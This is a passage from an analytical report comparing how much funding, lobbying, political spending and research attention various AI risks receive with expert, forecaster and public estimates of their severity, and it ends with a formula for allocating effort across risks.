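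### Money for three little-covered risks

Multi-agent risk has the clearest funding figure of the three. In 2026 Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, the British research agency ARIA, the Cooperative AI Foundation and Google.org issued a call for proposals on multi-agent safety, offering up to $10 million in total. Single awards can reach $1 million over one or two years. The call closed in August, and by November the funders had not announced any winners. Macroscopic also lists cooperation between advanced AI systems among its interests, and it provided the $15 million that launched the Cooperative AI Foundation.

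The $10 million is about half a percent of the 2026 total. Classifying Nvidia's computing time as money for multi-agent risk, because it is for research on agents, would add another $50 million a year to the funding counted for that risk. This would probably be a mistake, since most research on the safety of agents concerns one agent at a time, but a coder working from the announcement alone could easily make it.

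For power concentration, the evidence is mostly funders' lists of interests. In 2024 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that also makes grants, offered up to $4 million for projects on the subject. The Berlin-based GTR AI Safety Fund has €50 million to spend over three to seven years and names power concentration as one of six areas. An equal split would give power concentration €1.2 million to €2.8 million a year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round included $31 million for a track called "Freedom", some of which may go to this risk. Broader campaigns against the power of large technology companies have other sources of money, which a map limited to AI would leave out.

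AI welfare has at least two interested funders, but there is no published total and no way to estimate even roughly how much money there is. Macroscopic names it as a priority, although AI governance is the only AI programme on its staff page. Longview has had a private fund for "digital minds", but its web page no longer works and Longview has not said how much the fund holds.

### Lobbying

American lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* counted more than 3,500 people who lobbied on AI that year, a quarter of all federal lobbyists. The count includes anyone whose disclosures mentioned AI, autonomous vehicles or data centres even once. These lobbyists came from nearly every sector, including health care, media, finance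 and defence, according to Public Citizen's *One in Four Federal Lobbyists Now Work on AI*. Many were probably more interested in how their clients could use AI than in its risks.

POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier. Meta alone spent $5.9 million that quarter, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

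Disclosures also name the subjects of lobbying. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) summarises those for the second quarter of 2026:

- Meta ($5.99 million) lobbied on online child safety, privacy, AI transparency and energy infrastructure.
- Anthropic (nearly $2 million) lobbied on export controls, cybersecurity, AI safety standards, military procurement and AI in health care.
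- OpenAI ($1.2 million) lobbied on copyright, cloud computing, cybersecurity and privacy.

Multi-agent risk and AI welfare don't appear among these subjects. Power concentration doesn't appear by name either, though Gold reports that AI companies raised antitrust law in the following quarter. A disclosure lists the subject but not the company's position, so a company that lobbies on antitrust may want the law loosened. Likewise, Meta's lobbying on child safety doesn't place it among the groups pushing to protect children, since members of Congress often criticize the company on that subject. The main subject in 2025 was whether federal law should override state AI rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Hill Watch Live* (2026). That dispute affects many risks at once.

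In the EU, companies and associations declare one sum for all their lobbying, so nobody can isolate the part about AI. LobbyControl's *Lobby League 2026* (2026) covers 173 companies and industry associations that each declare at least €1 million a year. *Tech giants top lobbying spending* (Pisonero Hernández) reports that together they declared nearly €382 million, of which €73 million came from large technology companies, more than from any other sector. Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules* describes an earlier count for the whole digital industry of €151 million a year and 890 full-time lobbyists. When these lobbyists met EU officials in early 2025, AI regulation and the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI were often on the agenda.

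These figures come from companies' own declarations and leave out civil-society groups, so they can't show how much each side spends. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back* (2026) argues that the industry's influence is visible in the European Commission's proposal to weaken parts of the AI Act. Both organisations campaign against corporate lobbying. Similarity between a company's demands and a proposal is also weak evidence of influence, because officials may have wanted the same changes anyway.

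### Election money

American election spending is easier to divide by side. Much of it passes through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 congressional seats in the 2026 midterms.

The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. It raised $80.8 million and spent $37.6 million, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*. The founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz gave $50 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million. The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Its Democratic and Republican committees had spent $26.4 million by 1 December, according to Transformer.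 Leading the Future therefore spent about 1.4 times as much as Public First, so Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a nonprofit that favours AI safeguards, exaggerated when he told POGO that "all of the money" was on the side of no regulation.

However, much of the money for stronger regulation also comes from the industry. Citation Needed's *Public First* describes Anthropic as the network's main funder and notes that critics think the company is promoting rules that would help its business. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic has given millions of dollars to the network's nonprofit arm on the condition that none of it goes to elections. Anthropic's staff have given to the super PACs separately, including $1 million from its chief executive, Dario Amodei.

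Some donors are unknown. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports that $20 million of that came from Anthropic, and the nonprofit doesn't have to name its other donors. Leading the Future has a nonprofit affiliate that doesn't have to name its donors either.

The two networks spent more on Alex Bores than on any other candidate. Bores, who co-wrote New York's law on the safety of advanced AI models, ran in a Democratic primary for Congress. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million to oppose him, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. He lost despite the larger spending on his side, but the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, so spending totals alone are a poor guide to the agenda.

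Groups that speak for the people harmed are much smaller. The Guardrails Alliance, which describes itself as a group of workers and activists, spent $612,000 in a North Carolina race, according to *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026).

Foundations appear to spend much more on AI safety than is spent on AI lobbying. The safety grants on Manifund's list for 2025 came to more than four times what lobbyists earned from AI work that year. But American charities can do only limited lobbying and can't support candidates, and many of the grants pay for research and training. Research on a risk can therefore be well funded while almost nobody raises the risk in Congress.

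### Who gains from raising each risk

A constituency table covers the same four questions for every risk. The last two need separate columns because the people who would gain from raising an issue are often not the people with money. The entries below are judgements based on the funding figures and on who has an obvious stake.

| Risk | Who bears the harm | Who would pay for a remedy | Who earns money or standing by raising it | Who has money to raise it |
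|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks and weapons | The public; attacked organisations | AI developers; software owners | Security firms; defence agencies | Governments; AI companies; safety foundations |
| AI pursuing its own goals | Everyone | Leading AI developers | Safety researchers; developers with a reputation for caution | Coefficient Giving; Anthropic |
| Inequality and worse jobs | Workers; people seeking a first job | Employers; taxpayers | Trade unions; politicians | Unions; present-harm foundations |
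| Unsafe use by children | Children; parents | Chatbot companies | Parents' groups; politicians; lawyers | Law firms; OpenAI Foundation |
| Environmental harm | Neighbours of data centres; electricity customers | Data-centre owners | Local campaigners; politicians | Environmental charities |
| Power concentration | Citizens; smaller companies | The largest AI companies and their investors | Rival companies; competition lawyers | A few foundations; rivals, when it suits them |
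| Multi-agent risk | Users of agents; bystanders | Developers and users of agents | A small group of researchers | Schmidt Sciences; Macroscopic; Google DeepMind |
| AI welfare | AI systems, if they have interests | AI developers | Some philosophers and researchers | Macroscopic; Longview's donors |

Action against cyberattacks has the strongest support. Security firms sell defenses, governments need them, and Anthropic and OpenAI lobby on the subject. Power concentration is in nearly the opposite position, because the companies that would lose from a remedy are among the biggest spenders on lobbying.

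Work on multi-agent risk has few supporters but no obvious opponents. No company's business depends on its agents colluding with another company's agents, except perhaps for some pricing software. If multi-agent risk is neglected, the reason is therefore more likely to be indifference than obstruction. Either could plausibly explain neglect of power concentration.

The table's row on environmental harm is also surprising, because Stan reports that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on the day of the midterms. Opponents could succeed without a rich patron because the harm is concentrated in particular places and the measures gave residents a direct vote. Olson's argument applies less to a few thousand neighbours of a data centre than to millions of scattered consumers.

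### How a moral aim can replace self-interest

Olson's self-interested member counts only their own benefit, but a donor with a moral aim also counts other people's. If the total benefit is *V*, the campaign costs *C*, and the donor values a dollar of other people's benefit at *a* dollars of their own, the donor will pay when *aV* is greater than *C*.

Suppose again that a $2 million campaign would secure a rule worth a total of $100 million to ten million households. No household would pay for it alone, but a rich donor who gains nothing personally will pay if they value a stranger's dollar at more than two cents (*a* > 0.02). Very little altruism is enough when the benefits are large and one person can afford the whole cost. The same reasoning applies to AI welfare, where the possible beneficiaries have no money and no vote.

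Once the grants begin, self-interest can help keep the issue on the agenda, because the researchers who receive them have salaries, careers and reputations that depend on it. The risk of AI systems pursuing their own goals probably gained an organised constituency this way, even though the harm would fall on everyone and much of it lies in the future.

A constituency of this kind depends on its donors' opinions, which can change. The Navigation Fund once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but the money seems never to have arrived, and the announcement is gone from its website. Donors may also have their own financial interests. Coefficient Giving says it gives away by default any shares it acquires by investing in AI companies, so that its policy grants stay independent. Astralis takes no money from major AI companies.

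Another option is to seek support from an existing constituency. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Whittlestone recommends proposals that reduce AI risks and also serve goals that governments already have. One example is preparing for attacks on power and water systems, which a government will want to do regardless of its views on AI. This approach suits some risks better than others. Work on multi-agent risk could appeal to financial regulators who worry about market crashes caused by trading software, but it is hard to think of an existing government priority that would also protect AI systems' own interests.

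### Which risks move the public

Voters may still support action on a risk that has no rich backer. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested which messages about AI would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The study surveyed 1,063 people in the United States on 20 and 21 October 2025, using 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, each asking for the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. A message chosen equally often as most and least compelling scores about zero.

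| Theme | Result |
|---|---|
| Jobs | Highest average score |
| Children | Also high, and the most consistent across messages |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Modest |
| Inequality | More often picked as least persuasive |
| Mental health | Low, largely because of one unpopular message |
| Existential risk | Lowest average score |

Without the unpopular message about an AI therapist, mental health would have averaged around zero. Each theme had only three messages, so one badly worded sentence can change a theme's rank. The results for jobs and existential risk are more reliable because similar patterns appeared across most demographic groups, although respondents aged 18 to 24 placed existential risk fourth out of six.

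The method compares messages only with one another, so jobs could come first even if nobody in the survey would ever sign a petition. In focus groups, people cared about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and often thought retraining was their own responsibility. Trippenbach and colleagues also work for organisations that want to mobilise the public, and their paper argues for the kind of message that won. They may be right, but a count of real signatures would be better evidence.

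The ranking differs sharply from where philanthropists put their money. Messages about existential risk were the least persuasive, although the largest foundations back work on it. Job losses have stronger popular appeal but get far less money from the safety funders. A campaign about jobs or children could therefore probably grow without a large donor. The six themes did not include power concentration, multi-agent risk or AI welfare. Inequality is the closest to power concentration, and its low score is discouraging, though respondents aged 25 to 34 were the most receptive to it.

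## Using surveys to judge how much attention a risk deserves

AI welfare appears in none of the 684 US federal documents that Hung and colleagues studied. Judging whether that is too few requires an independent estimate of how much attention the risk deserves. Researchers can't measure this directly, so they mostly ask experts, forecasters or the public.

A measure of how much attention a risk deserves is independent if it doesn't depend on how much attention the risk already gets. Last year's research spending would not be independent at all, because a risk that nobody had funded would seem to deserve nothing. A poll of legislators would be a poor way to judge which risks need legislation, since they would probably name the ones they had already been debating. Expert ratings are better, but experts also tend to study whatever they are paid to study, so their ratings may favor funded risks.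 Independence is a matter of degree, and it helps to know which risks a measure is likely to overrate or underrate.

### How the survey of 272 experts worked

The most detailed yardstick for AI risks is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 experts from 37 countries. It used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see how the others answered and why, and can then revise their answers. The survey had three rounds, in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

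Each expert rated only those of the 24 risks on the MIT list that they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, an expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm that it might cause over the next five years. The scale defined each level for ten areas of harm, four of which appear below.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms | Privacy |
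|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Minor violations at most | Contained breach of basic data at most |
| 2. Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference | Breach affecting up to 1,000 people |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression | Breach affecting up to a million people |
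| 4. Severe | Up to a million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover | Breach affecting over a million people |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over a million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse | Total surveillance state |

The other six areas were infrastructure, property, the environment, toxic content, unequal treatment and human rights. MIT FutureTech, the research group that ran the survey, says it told the experts to use the highest level that applied if a risk could cause several kinds of harm.

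They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and companies carry on as they are and add no new precautions against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce them. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the second description short, so experts may have imagined quite different policies.

To get one number per risk, the researchers multiplied each severity level by its probability and added the results. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* gives the example of a risk with a 20% chance of negligible harm, 30% minor, 30% substantial, 15% severe and 5% catastrophic. With the levels scored from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), the products are 0.2, 0.6, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.25, which add up to a mean severity of 2.55.

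### Which risks the experts rated as most severe

The table shows the five risks with the highest mean severity under business as usual. The last two columns give the average probability of catastrophic harm, with 95% intervals for the first scenario.

| Risk | Mean severity (out of 5) | Catastrophe, business as usual | Catastrophe, pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
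| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power concentration | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | Below 10% |

The order within the top five means very little, because only 0.05 points separate first from fifth and the intervals are wide. The intervals show only how much the average might change with a different set of similar experts, not how likely the experts are to be right.

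Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Five stayed above 10% even with pragmatic mitigations: dangerous capabilities (12%), weapons and cyberattacks (12%), environmental harm (12%), power concentration (11%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). Environmental harm and inequality are not among the five most severe risks, so the choice of scenario and summary figure affects which risks seem to deserve the most attention. PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* (2026) puts environmental harm at 17% before mitigation, higher than false information, which has the higher mean severity.

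A funder may care more about how much precautions would help. The estimated chance of catastrophe falls between the two scenarios by more than half for competitive dynamics, about two-fifths for power concentration, and less than a third for environmental harm. These differences are only a rough guide to what is worth funding, since the experts didn't say which precautions they had in mind or what those would cost.

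*Expert Survey* (2025) addressed this more directly by scoring areas of AI safety and security research on importance multiplied by tractability, meaning how much progress researchers could make in two years with $10 million. If both scores are out of five, an area with 5 for importance and 2 for tractability gets 10, while one with 4 for both gets 16. Research on interactions between AI agents consistently ranked high, although multi-agent risk is not among the five most severe risks in the Delphi survey. A risk can therefore deserve more research than its severity alone would suggest. Conversely, eight areas rated highly important were not tractable on that budget, so a shortage of small projects in them would be reasonable.

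### Who is vulnerable and who is responsible

In the same survey, the experts used five-point scales to rate seven groups on their vulnerability to AI risks and their responsibility for addressing them. The ratings show a mismatch between the most vulnerable people and the most responsible organisations. For nearly every risk, AI users and people affected by AI without using it had median vulnerability scores of 4 or 5, but the non-users scored only 2 or 3 for responsibility on most risks. Developers and governance bodies scored 4 or 5 for responsibility. Companies that provide computing power and data scored about 2 for vulnerability on most risks.

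The panel agreed most about the extremes. Saeri and colleagues counted a rating as a consensus if, among other conditions, at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median. The panel reached consensus on 81% of "extremely vulnerable" ratings but only 14% of "moderately vulnerable" ones.

These ratings help explain neglect, but they shouldn't be added to a severity score. A risk isn't more serious just because the people it threatens aren't the ones who could prevent it.

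### How the scale affects the ranking

The survey ranked 24 risks both by severity and by how often experts chose them as a top concern. All 272 experts chose up to three. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, followed by power concentration (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), and then loss of consensus reality and dangerous capabilities, tied at 21.6%. If everyone had picked three at random, each risk would have got 12.5%. Overreliance and unsafe use ranked 8th as a top concern but 20th by severity.

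Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside a person's field may seem more striking, or that the scale misses some of what people worry about. The scale itself is good evidence for the second explanation. The MIT definition of overreliance includes emotional dependence on AI and weaker social ties, but none of the ten areas of harm covers loneliness or mental health. An expert who thought chatbots would leave millions of people lonely would have had to record this under another heading or leave it out.

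AI welfare fits the scale even less well, because no area of harm included harm to AI systems. The experts were told to adapt the human rights column, which many found difficult. They also weren't all rating the same risk. One thought it more than 99.999% likely that the risk was nothing, but wrote that otherwise AI systems might suffer far more than all factory-farmed animals ever have. Another worried mainly that people would make harmful decisions in the false belief that AI systems could suffer. Saeri and colleagues left AI welfare out of the main figures and warned that its low ratings don't mean that experts consider it unimportant.

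There is a similar problem with harm to animals. The scale counted the extinction of a species as severe environmental damage, but had no direct way to record the suffering of individual animals. The MIT list of risks has no category for this suffering either.

Some severity levels group harms that are hard to compare. For example, "severe" covers both a data breach affecting two million people and several hundred thousand deaths. Mean severity also treats the five levels as equally far apart. A risk that is certain to cause substantial harm has a mean of 3, and so does one with an even chance of negligible or catastrophic harm, even though the first might kill 50 people and the second two million. For anyone who mainly wants to prevent disasters, the probability of catastrophe is therefore a better measure than mean severity.

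Finally, several categories can include the same disaster. MIT Sloan describes competitive dynamics as a condition that makes other risks worse, rather than a single harm. Suppose a company rushes out an unsafe model and terrorists use it to make a pathogen. An expert could reasonably count the deaths under competitive dynamics, dangerous capabilities, and weapons. Adding the probabilities of these three risks would then count the disaster three times.

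### What forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate predictions. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports their estimates of the chance that, by the end of 2050, AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. The experts and superforecasters put the chance of this happening by 2031 at no more than one in four.

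That is hard to reconcile with the Delphi survey. Its experts gave dangerous capabilities alone a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, and their threshold was a million deaths, not 50. The definitions explain part of the difference, because the Delphi survey also counted intangible harms, such as the collapse of democracy, and didn't require a catastrophe to be a single event. Losses of $20 billion a year from biased software would reach $100 billion in five years without any disaster that made the news. The Delphi experts probably also gave higher estimates because they were rating their own fields.

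The Delphi probabilities are therefore more useful for comparing risks than as predictions. Saeri and colleagues note that their estimates are within an order of magnitude of those on forecasting platforms, but the true figure could still be 2% or 3% where the panel said 20%.

How much of each probability is due to AI is also unclear. A reader commenting on a post by Slattery (2026), one of the survey's authors, asked whether the answers would have been much different if the questions had covered all causes of harm. If not, experts may simply associate AI with every danger. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel partly addressed this question by estimating the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity, both from AI and from any cause. The median expert attributes about two-thirds of the total risk this century to AI if AI progress is rapid, and roughly 30% if it is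 slow.

Superforecasters' predictions are not clearly more reliable than experts'. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored predictions that 169 people made in 2022 on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025, and found that the two groups did about equally well. However, skill at predicting the next three years may not carry over to predicting rare disasters.

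Forecasts also go out of date quickly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the panel predicted the length of software tasks that AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by how long the tasks would take a human expert. The median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. By 8 May, before the survey had closed, a model had reached 3.1 hours. Ratings of AI risks from late 2025 may be similarly out of date.

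### What the public fears

In November and December 2025, Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans. The most common fear was job loss (64%), followed by "cognitive dependency" (56%), in which people can no longer think for themselves, and misinformation (52%). Respondents were generally more worried about misuse of AI than about AI systems pursuing their own goals.

Other surveys produced a different order. Verasight's *What worries people about AI* (2026) found that 86% of 1,519 Americans were at least somewhat concerned about misinformation, 82% about job loss and 81% about bias. *Study Report*, by Travis M., describes an October 2025 survey of 403 Americans by Clearer Thinking, a website about reasoning and decision-making. Misinformation ranked first of 16 concerns, followed by scams and authoritarian control. Job loss was fourth, and the suffering of AI systems was clearly last.

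| Source | What people answered | Top three |
|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | How severe each risk in their field was | Dangerous capabilities; competitive dynamics; weapons and cyberattacks |
| Saeri and colleagues | Which three of 24 risks concerned them most | Weapons and cyberattacks; power concentration; disinformation and influence |
| Forecasting Research Institute | What would cause a major harm event | Infrastructure errors; cyberattacks; military systems |
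| Anthropic | What they feared about AI | Job loss; cognitive dependency; misinformation |
| Verasight | How concerned they were about each risk | Misinformation; job loss; bias |
| Travis M. | How concerned they were about each of 16 risks | Misinformation; scams and manipulation; authoritarian control |

Part of this variation comes from differences in which risks the surveys listed. Travis M.'s list had no entry for races between AI developers or for the environmental effects of AI, which became prominent while the survey was under way. A low public ranking for such races may therefore just mean that nobody asked about them.

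When a survey asks people to rate each risk separately, their answers often reflect how anxious they are in general. In the Clearer Thinking survey, people who worried about one risk tended to worry about the others, and a single factor explained about half of the variation in answers. Asking people to choose three risks from a list is a better guide to how they would divide limited attention, because it forces them to set priorities.

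Opinions also differ between groups and can change quickly. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 73% of Americans under 30 expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 61% in 2024. Among people aged 65 and over, the share rose from 58% to 63%. GZERO Media (2026) reports on an international poll in which job losses, loss of human control and misuse were among the most common fears, and the gap between countries was growing.

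### What disagreement can reveal

Two groups may rank a risk differently because one knows something the other doesn't, because they have different values, or because they answered different questions. The disagreement suggests possible neglect when the attention the risk gets matches the lower ranking and the group that gave that ranking has a reason to overlook the risk.

Emotional dependence on AI is a good example. The Delphi experts put overreliance near the bottom for severity, yet cognitive dependency was the second most common fear in Anthropic's survey. In the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, 68.4% of experts and 66.7% of the public thought AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships over the next 20 years, so the low severity rating probably has more to do with the scale than with a belief that the harm won't happen. Strauss and colleagues also found no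 papers on relationships with chatbots in their high-risk category, so both the severity ratings and their sample of research miss this kind of harm.

Job loss is a less clear case. The public often puts it at or near the top, while the Delphi experts put it in neither of their top fives. It could easily pass their financial threshold, since a million people who each lost $50,000 a year for two years would lose $100 billion in total. But one of the experts, quoted by PPC Land, objected that the question counted losses even if AI was beneficial on balance. People who subtract the gains will rate job loss much lower than people who think mainly of those losing their jobs, and more data won't settle this disagreement because it is about values.

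Agreement between experts and the public can also mislead. Both gave AI welfare low ratings, but the experts had no suitable scale for rating it. Travis M. suggests that the public may dismiss AI suffering partly because no prominent people tell them to take it seriously. If so, the public is unconcerned partly because the issue is off the agenda, and that lack of concern can't be used as evidence that the issue should stay off it.

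People can also think AI is dangerous and still welcome it. Experts were much more likely than the public to expect a major harm event, but they were more likely to expect AI's overall effect on the United States to be positive (57.5% versus 42%). General optimism or pessimism about AI is therefore a poor measure of any particular risk.

### Experts and the existing agenda

Members of the Delphi panel needed either at least two years in a relevant post (for example, at an AI laboratory, safety organisation, think tank or university) or at least three substantial research contributions. This is a sensible way to find knowledgeable people, but it selects those who already work on the agenda. A union organiser who had spent ten years dealing with software that manages warehouse workers might not have qualified.

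The panel was narrow in other ways. Of those who gave a region, 79% were in Europe or North America and only two people were in Africa. About 45% worked at universities, and 68% were men. Of the 826 people whose invitations the researchers could track, 20% completed the survey. Others nominated themselves, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than experts in general.

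Expert surveys could understate or overstate how neglected a risk is. If experts learn which risks are serious from the papers and grants that make up the research agenda, their ratings will follow existing attention, and real neglect will be harder to see. But people who choose to specialise in an obscure risk probably think it unusually serious, so their ratings would make it look more neglected than it is.

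Comparing specialists with the whole panel helps to separate these effects. The 80 people who claimed expertise in power concentration ranked it fourth for severity, and it came second among the whole panel's top concerns, so its high rating doesn't depend on specialists alone. Specialists ranked overreliance lower than the whole panel did, which again suggests that the scale is the problem.

A smaller concern is that Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the work and reviewed its design, and that two of its employees co-wrote the paper. Saeri and colleagues say the bank did not influence the analysis, and they have published their data for others to check.

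Vivid risks may get higher ratings than gradual ones because a cyberattack that causes $100 billion of damage is easier to imagine than a slow loss of bargaining power that costs workers the same amount. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that this could have biased their results. If it did, power concentration and inequality may deserve even more attention than the ratings suggest.

More specific questions can reduce this problem because they leave respondents less to interpret. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity estimated the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached certain levels of skill, such as matching a team of experts at solving problems in virology. A constant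 1.5% a year comes to about 7% over five years. This estimate is easier to check and compare because it has a defined event, a defined condition and a baseline without the AI advance.

### What incident records add

Records of past harm don't depend on what anyone can imagine. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, about twice the 2022 figure. Such records can show whether a harm is growing and whether earlier forecasts were right. They can also draw attention to ordinary harms that experts find less interesting than disasters.

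Deciding how much of the harm to attribute to AI is difficult. The FBI's total includes crimes in which AI played no part. Forecasters can estimate AI's contribution by comparing scenarios. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expects recorded losses of $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid, so faster progress would add about $24 billion. Attribution is even harder in war. One Delphi expert thought that AI-enhanced drones had caused between 1,000 and 100,000 additional casualties in Ukraine.

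Incident records are also less independent of news coverage than they seem. Many AI incident databases rely heavily on press reports, so a harm that journalists ignore will be missing from both the news and the databases. Nobody reports a gradual shift of power from parliaments to companies the way a user might report a scam. A low count can also result from successful precautions, in which case cutting attention to the risk would be a mistake.

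Most importantly, an incident record can't include a disaster that hasn't happened yet. A disaster with a 5% chance of happening each year has a 77% chance of not happening in five years, so a clean record over five years would be weak evidence that the risk was small. Incident records are therefore a good measure of fraud, privacy breaches and other frequent harms, but they can't replace judgement about rare catastrophes or AI welfare.

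## Comparing attention with severity, with a worked example

Experts in the Delphi survey gave power concentration an 18% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, and 3.1% of US federal AI documents mention it. An analyst can't compare these numbers directly, because one is a probability and the other is a share of documents. To say that the risk gets too little attention, the analyst first has to convert the 18% into a share of attention.

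The people who built the MIT repository planned to make similar comparisons. According to ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks*, they intended to use their list to look for shortcomings in how organisations respond, such as everyone focusing on one risk and overlooking others of similar importance.

### The gap as a difference and as a ratio

Let *a* be a risk's share of all the attention in some collection, and *d* the share it deserves according to a yardstick. The attention gap is then either a difference or a ratio:

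*g* = *a* − *d*

*r* = *a* / *d*

A negative difference, or a ratio below one, means that the risk gets less attention than the yardstick supports. The two measures can give very different impressions. If one risk has 1% of the attention and deserves 4%, while another has 17% and deserves 20%, both are three percentage points short, but the first gets a quarter of what it deserves and the second gets 85%. The difference shows how much attention would have to move, which is useful for dividing a budget. The ratio is better for spotting small risks that almost everyone overlooks, but it is less reliable for them because one or two extra documents can double it.

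One document can mention several risks, so coverage figures for a whole list usually add up to far more than 100% and can't be read as shares of attention. Dividing each risk's mentions by the mentions of all risks gives its share. Multi-agent risk, for example, appears in 1.3% of the federal documents but accounts for only 0.3% of the mentions.

### How much attention does severity justify?

The intuitive rule that a risk twice as severe deserves twice the attention depends on an assumption about what extra effort achieves. Saeri and colleagues point out that ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, gives similar advice, that effort should be proportional to expected harm.

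Suppose that a share *x<sub>i</sub>* of all effort goes to risk *i*. Let *s<sub>i</sub>* be the risk's severity, meaning the expected harm, and *t<sub>i</sub>* its tractability, meaning how readily effort reduces that harm. If returns are logarithmic, the harm prevented is

*B<sub>i</sub>* = *s<sub>i</sub>t<sub>i</sub>* ln(*x<sub>i</sub>*) + constant

This means every doubling of effort prevents the same amount of harm. Going from one researcher to two helps as much as going from 100 to 200. The benefit of a little more effort is the derivative, *s<sub>i</sub>t<sub>i</sub>* / *x<sub>i</sub>*.

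In the best division of effort, this benefit is the same for every risk. If it weren't, moving some effort from a risk where it does less good to one where it does more would prevent more harm. So *s<sub>i</sub>t<sub>i</sub>* / *x<sub>i</sub>* equals some constant λ for all risks, which gives *x<sub>i</sub>* = *s<sub>i</sub>t<sub>i</sub>* / λ. The shares have to add up to one, so λ is the sum of all the products, and the share that a risk deserves is

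*d<sub>i</sub>* = *s<sub>i</sub>t<sub>i</sub>* / Σ<sub>j</sub> *s<sub>j</sub>t<sub>j</sub>*

Suppose three risks have severities of 20, 10 and 10 and tractabilities of 1, 1 and 3. Multiplying severity by tractability gives 20, 10 and 30, so the risks should get a third, a sixth and a half of the effort. The third risk is half as severe as the first but should get more effort because work on it achieves more. If all three were equally tractable, the shares would depend on severity alone, as ISO 31000 recommends.

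The formula is only as good as its assumptions, and several of them often fail:

- **Returns may shrink faster or slower.** Suppose the benefit of a little more effort is *s<sub>i</sub>t<sub>i</sub>* / *x<sub>i</sub><sup>η</sup>*. The best share is then proportional to (*s<sub>i</sub>t<sub>i</sub>*)<sup>1/η</sup>, and the logarithmic case is η = 1. A risk whose product is four times another's deserves four times the effort in that case, but only twice as much if η = 2, and 16 times as much if η = ½.
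- **Some work has a minimum size.** A logarithmic curve makes the first dollar spent on any risk enormously valuable, so the formula gives every risk something. In practice a tenth of a researcher may achieve nothing, and it can be right to leave a minor risk alone.
- **Work on one risk can reduce another.** Better tools for seeing inside a model may help with both hidden goals and hidden bias. A risk that benefits from such work needs less of its own.
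- **The severity estimate may already reflect existing work.** If precautions have made a risk small, the formula will recommend cutting the attention that keeps it small.

The formula also applies to everyone's combined effort. A single foundation should usually give more to risks that others have underfunded, rather than copy the ideal shares in its own budget.

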